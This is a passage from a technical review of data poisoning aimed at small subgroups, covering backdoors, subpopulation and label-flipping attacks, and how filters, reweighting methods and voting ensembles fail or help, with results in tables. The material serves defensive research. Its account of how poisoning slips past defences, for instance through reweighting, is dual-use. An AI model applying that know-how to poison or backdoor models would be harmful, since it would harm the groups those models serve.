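Some methods that try to help small groups without knowing who belongs to them can give poisoned examples a similar advantage. Just Train Twice trains one model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives those examples extra weight when training a second model. This assumes that the misclassified examples come mostly from neglected groups, but poisoned examples are also hard to learn, so the method can give them extra weight too.

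In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on bird photographs under a subpopulation attack with 2% poison. It picked out 95% of the pictures in the smallest group, waterbirds photographed on land, and 98% of the poison, but only 5% of the pictures in the largest groups. Across several attacks and two such methods, giving the selected examples extra weight raised the attacker's success rate by 15 to 97 percentage points. The smallest group and the poison looked so alike that the developer could hardly boost the group's weight without also strengthening the attack.

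### Recent work

Newer attacks have not yet been properly tested against models with fairness constraints. Chan and Tong tested theirs only on models without them, reasoning that many deployed systems have no fairness measures. Two proposals from 2026 concern training shared by several participants. *FairMean* replaces the usual training objective with one meant to be fairer, and proves that, without poisoning, the new objective's best solution is at least as fair as the usual one's by the paper's own measure. *Fairis* weights participants by a fairness score, because an attacker's update can look normal in size and accuracy and still make the shared model unfair.

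The most useful experiment would run Chan and Tong's attack, with the same poison, on models trained with no fairness constraint, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It should keep the hard records in the clean data and vary the size of the smallest group. The theory predicts that equalised odds will do worst when that group's share of the data is about equal to the attacker's, and that equal opportunity will do worst when the group is somewhat larger.

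## Defending a model when the target group is unknown

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the population and an attack lowers the model's accuracy on it by 50 percentage points. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If a developer tests the model on 10,000 records and it gets about 85% right, the standard error is about 0.36 points, so the drop looks like chance. The drop would be clear in the group's 50 test records, where the model might get 45 right before the attack and 20 after. A developer who doesn't know which group to look at has to remove the poison from the training data, train in a way that limits its effect, or check many groups.

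### Removing the examples that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues tested two defences designed to counter attacks on overall accuracy. One of them, TRIM, trains a model on all the data and computes the loss of every training example. It sets aside the examples with the highest loss, as many as the developer believes are poisoned, and retrains on the rest. It then recomputes the loss of every example, including those it set aside, and repeats the process until the selection stops changing.

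SEVER uses gradients instead of losses. An example's gradient shows which way the example pulls the model's weights. If the poisoned examples all pull the same way, the gradients vary more in that direction. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie furthest along it, retrains and repeats.

The researchers gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. The table shows target damage in percentage points for four of the hardest-hit clusters of faces in UTKFace at α = 2.

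| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

TRIM undid the attack on the first cluster but did not help the fourth, where the two-point increase could come from a single picture. TRIM and SEVER both look useful on average, but an attacker who can choose the target cares about the worst case. At α = 1, the largest damage fell only from 26 points to 18 with TRIM and to 21 with SEVER.

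Even these improvements may be overstated. The researchers picked the clusters that the attack had damaged most in models trained without a defense, so part of the improvement is probably luck. The clusters they left out may also include some that TRIM makes worse. On film reviews at α = 2, TRIM did not reduce the damage when only the last layers of the language model were trained, and reduced it by about 8% when all the layers were trained.

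### When the filter removes the honest examples

TRIM relies on the model fitting clean examples better than poisoned ones, but within a small group the model can fit the poisoned ones better. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression on three artificial groups of 20 points each. They added 30 poisoned points to one group, and the model became more likely to predict the attacker's label there. TRIM then removed the real points instead of the poisoned ones, which left the model more biased than it was without a defence. SEVER gave similar results.

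A model that can give only one answer for the whole group illustrates the impossibility theorem. With 20 honest labels and 30 false ones, it fits the data best by giving the false label a probability of 60%. The logarithmic loss is then 0.92 on each honest example and 0.51 on each false one. TRIM has to drop 30 examples, so it drops all 20 honest ones first, leaving only false labels in the group. If the attacker had added ten points instead of 30, the losses would be 0.41 on each honest example and 1.10 on each false one, and TRIM would have removed exactly the poison.

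The face results are less clear-cut, since TRIM worked best at α = 2, where false labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one. This may be because correct labels on similar faces outside the cluster also influence a linear last layer, and can outweigh the remaining poison once TRIM has removed some of it.

### Looking for odd internal representations

The other two defences that Jagielski and colleagues tested were built to detect backdoors. Activation clustering splits all the training examples with one label into two clusters, based on how the network represents them internally, and treats the smaller cluster as poison. Spectral signatures also works one label at a time. It finds the direction in which the representations vary most around their average and removes the examples furthest along it. The developer then retrains on what is left.

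| Model and attack | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before (points) | Damage after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer trained, α = 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, last layer trained, α = 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews, all layers trained, α = 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
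| Film reviews, all layers trained, α = 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Random deletion is a useful baseline, because deleting 15% of the data at random removes about 15% of the poison. On the film reviews, spectral signatures did slightly worse than random deletion, and activation clustering found only 1.4 times as much poison as random deletion would have.

Activation clustering removed every poisoned face, but it also removed more than 40 clean images for each poisoned one. The attack had added around 40 images to about 7,000, and the defence removed about 1,800. Because no poison was left when the model was retrained, the remaining 18.8 points of damage must come from the loss of clean data or from chance. Accuracy outside the group also fell by 3.8 points.

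### Rare groups lose the most honest examples

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a defence may mistake harmless differences between groups for an attack. Most filters score each training example by how unusual it is and remove those that score above a threshold. Honest examples from an atypical group also score high. They therefore recommend measuring how often a filter removes honest examples from each group, and reporting both attack success and the defence's performance by group.

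A filter can have a low overall rate of wrongful removal and still remove most of a small group's honest examples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, including 50 from a rare group. If the filter removes 60% of the honest examples in that group and 2% of those elsewhere, it removes 2.3% of the honest data overall but leaves the rare group with only 20 records.

Such a filter can even help an attacker who has poisoned the rare group. If the group has 50 honest records and 50 false ones, and the filter removes 30 of the honest records but only 20 of the false ones, the poisoning ratio (false records to honest ones) rises from 1 to 1.5. Filtering improves the balance of labels in a group only if it removes a larger share of the false records than of the honest ones.

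Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured which training examples a filter removes. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. Most of the birds appear against a matching background, and waterbirds on land are the smallest group. In the subpopulation attack, the attacker labelled pictures of landbirds on land as "waterbird". A correctly labelled picture of a waterbird on land has the same label and the same kind of background, so a filter could easily confuse the two.

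The researchers tested EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. It eventually removed nearly all the poison, but it removed examples from the smallest group at about the same rate, and from the largest groups much more slowly. To find out how much this hurt accuracy, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version barred from removing any under-represented examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

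| Data and attack | Worst group, rare examples kept | Worst group, ordinary EPIc | Overall, rare examples kept | Overall, ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 | 55.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1 | 55.3 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 | 43.5 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 | 40.5 | 93.9 | 94.0 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. On Waterbirds the differences for the worst group are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the 14-point loss on CelebA is harder to dismiss as noise. This harm from the defence does not show up in overall accuracy, and neither does the harm from a subpopulation attack. Removing the rare examples also barely improved security, since the attacks succeeded about equally often in both versions.

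Cleaning the data before fairness-constrained training does not reliably protect the model. *FR-Train* (2020) reports tests on COMPAS and Adult with flipped labels, in which filtering first did not always improve accuracy and fairness, and could lower them.

*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a more careful filter that removes suspicious examples from one combination of group and label at a time, retrains, and checks the new model on clean validation data. The check shows which combination holds the most poison and keeps the filter from removing too many clean records. With two labels, each round takes four training runs for two groups, but would take 8,676 for the 4,338 groups that Rose and colleagues identified in Adult. The method therefore suits a developer who already has a short list of groups to protect.

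### Giving extra weight to badly served groups

A developer might try to protect small groups by giving their examples more weight. Just Train Twice, described in the previous section, gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong, which include most of the poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues isolated the effect of upweighting the poison by comparing ordinary Just Train Twice with a version that gave poison no extra weight.

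On Waterbirds, the subpopulation attack cut accuracy on its target by 0.8% in the restricted version and 31.4% in the ordinary one. EPIc's success against the same attack is therefore weak evidence, because the attack may hardly have worked without the extra weight. The target was one of the largest groups, and overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%, so a developer would have noticed. A backdoor in CelebA was much harder to spot. Its success rate rose from 0.3% to 97.7%, while accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 79% and overall accuracy fell by one point.

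A second method, GEORGE, clusters the model's representations within each class to find neglected groups, and gives small clusters more weight. On Waterbirds with a backdoor, the smallest cluster contained 93.4% of the smallest group and 98.5% of the poison. The extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0.4% to 15.8%.

The researchers also prove that using the loss to find neglected groups can fail. If a model is 98% confident, on average, that pictures of landbirds on land show landbirds, it gives the label "waterbird" an average probability of only 2%, so copies with that label have a high loss. An attacker who poisons the group that the model finds easiest therefore creates examples with a higher loss than those in any clean group. A method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples will then upweight the poison first. The proof covers two classes and two backgrounds, and assumes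 that the model's confidence varies little within each group.

The same ordering should also help a filter remove the poison before the rare examples, if it stopped at the right point. In practice, EPIc removed both together. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined filtering with extra weight, a strict filter left too few rare examples for the weighting to help, and a lenient one left enough poison for the weighting to amplify.

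Knowing the groups in advance doesn't solve the problem. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to whichever known group has the highest training loss. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports an experiment with two large groups of 450 examples each and a small group of 100, in which 20% of the labels in one large group were flipped at random. That group's loss stayed high because the model could not fit the false labels, so Group DRO trained on it alone and neglected the small group, whose labels were all correct. An attacker could flip labels deliberately to the same effect, without touching the small group's data.

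Related methods optimise for the worst-served part of the data without using group labels. *DORO* (2021) reports that flipping 20% of the labels in COMPAS barely affected ordinary training but seriously harmed two such methods. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes the approach as inherently sensitive to outliers.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) offers a partial remedy by giving extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can describe. Random label errors are scattered through the data, so no simple rule picks them out. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the method mostly ignored them, while Just Train Twice gave them weight. A subpopulation attack is a harder test because its false labels all fall in one group, often one that a few features describe, so a simple rule might well pick them out. Proofs that cover deliberately false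 labels exist only for very simple models. The algorithm in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) keeps worst-group loss within a constant factor of the best achievable under arbitrary label noise, but it trains only a single neuron.

### Voting among models that see separate data

Another approach leaves the poison in and limits its effect on the final decision. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the kind of vote described earlier, with k models that each train on a separate part of the data. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, for instance by taking the remainder when the sum of an image's pixel values is divided by k. An attacker who adds one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

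If nine models vote seven to two, the prediction is certain to survive any two added records, but at five to four a single record might reverse it. In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The guarantee holds whatever group the attacker had in mind, which makes it attractive when the target is unknown.

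More parts allow a larger margin, but each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the cost soon outweighs the gain:

| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Attack size that half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 images |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 images |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half are correct |

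The subpopulation attacks on CIFAR-10 at α = 1 added more than 100 images, far more than these guarantees cover. Levine and Feizi give a much stronger guarantee against attackers who can only change labels. Each model can then learn its features from all the images without their labels. With the training set split into 1,000 parts, the vote is 89.0% accurate and is guaranteed to stay correct on half the test images after 392 label flips. That guarantee does not cover an attacker who posts new examples on the web.

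Rare groups may get the weakest guarantees. If a group has 40 training examples and the developer splits the data into 250 parts, about 213 of the 250 models will never see a member of the group. Those models will still vote correctly if the rest of the data points to the right answer. But if the group is an exception to the general pattern, only about 37 models could learn it. The vote will then be wrong even without an attack, and the certificate will only guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning can't change the wrong answer. A group with 4,000 examples would have about 16 in each part.

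The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests the same, since inputs that take more clean data to learn should tolerate less poison. Nobody seems to have published these guarantees by demographic group, although a developer with group labels could easily calculate them.

*On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) provides indirect evidence from privacy research. It studies a system that also trains models on separate parts of the data, but adds random noise to the vote counts to protect individuals' records. It finds that this system can create accuracy gaps between groups, and that inputs close to the decision boundary are one cause. With 150 models, two possible answers and noise with a standard deviation of 50, the noise reverses a unanimous vote 1.7% of the time. By the same calculation, it reverses a vote of 100 to 50 about 24% of the time. A narrow margin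 would also weaken the guarantee against poisoning.

Better data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images, could help rare groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* reports that it doubled the guarantees of partition-and-vote on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a dataset of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. Augmentation helps a model learn more from each example, which should matter most where examples are scarce.

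Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flipped labels each model in the vote can withstand, instead of assuming that one flipped label can change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, their method with the data split into ten parts gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% higher than the older assumption gave with 1,000 parts. With ten parts, a group of 40 has about four examples in each, so nearly every model is trained on some of its members. The result applies to label flipping and relies on very wide networks, and the researchers did not test whether rare groups benefit.

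### Checking accuracy group by group

Carefully annotated validation data can reveal an attack that automatic defences miss. If the developer has thought of the targeted group, this takes little data. With 30 trusted examples from the group and a normal accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a drop of 30 points would stand out. The developer has to collect those 30 examples deliberately, because a random sample would need about 6,000 records to include 30 from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data.

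Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that leading clean-data defences use between ten and 1,000 trusted examples to learn what honest data look like. Even a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data. They expect these defences to remove honest minority examples along with the poison, unless someone balances the trusted set by group. It may be difficult both to keep such a set free of poison and to find enough labelled minority examples.

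Chan and Tong urge developers to monitor fairness measures. Developers also need to track error rates within each group, because an attack can make a model look fairer.

The number of groups is the harder problem. If a developer tested all 4,338 groups in Adult with a 1% false alarm rate for each, a clean model would produce about 43 false alarms. Bi and colleagues warn that finding unusual groups and measuring them on the same data exaggerates the differences, especially for small groups. The developer can search for suspicious groups in half of the validation data and confirm them in the other half, but a rare group may then have too few members in one half.

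Testing only broad groups avoids most false alarms but can miss the attack. A targeted cluster of 40 people might be spread across eight broad groups of 400, with five people in each. If the model misclassifies half of the cluster, accuracy in each broad group falls by only about 0.6 points. Clustering the validation data by the model's representation, as the attacker does, would be more likely to find such damage.

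Clean models also have high error on some groups, so high error alone does not prove an attack. A developer who trusts part of the training data could train a second model on only that part and compare the two models group by group. If the model trained on all the data does worse on a group, that group is worth investigating. More data usually improves accuracy, so such drops should be uncommon, but chance differences between training runs will produce some.

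### Protecting predicted weak points first

A developer who cannot protect every group could start with those that seem easiest to attack. For a locally dependent learner, each honest record added to a group forces the attacker to add another false one. Suppose three groups take 60, 90 and 300 poisoned records to attack, and the developer can collect 100 verified records. Giving 65 to the first group and 35 to the second raises the minimum needed to attack any group to 125. If the developer wrongly predicts that the third group is the target and gives it all 100, the attacker still needs only 60 to attack the first.

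Forecasts of which subgroups are most vulnerable are not yet good enough to rely on, because the best-tested measures apply to single images and worked on only one of two datasets. Even a perfect ranking of subgroups by vulnerability would do little against an attacker with a fixed target.

A developer could use the same rankings to guide human review. People would check the examples a filter flags, starting with those in the groups that seem weakest, and keep the clean ones, which would avoid some of the harm of deleting everything flagged. For the faces, that would have meant looking at about 1,800 pictures to find around 40 false labels. Review works only if a person can tell that a label is wrong, which is often possible for a photograph or a toxic comment but not for a census record, where no other field proves what someone earned. Review would also miss attacks that leave the labels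 correct, such as gradient matching.
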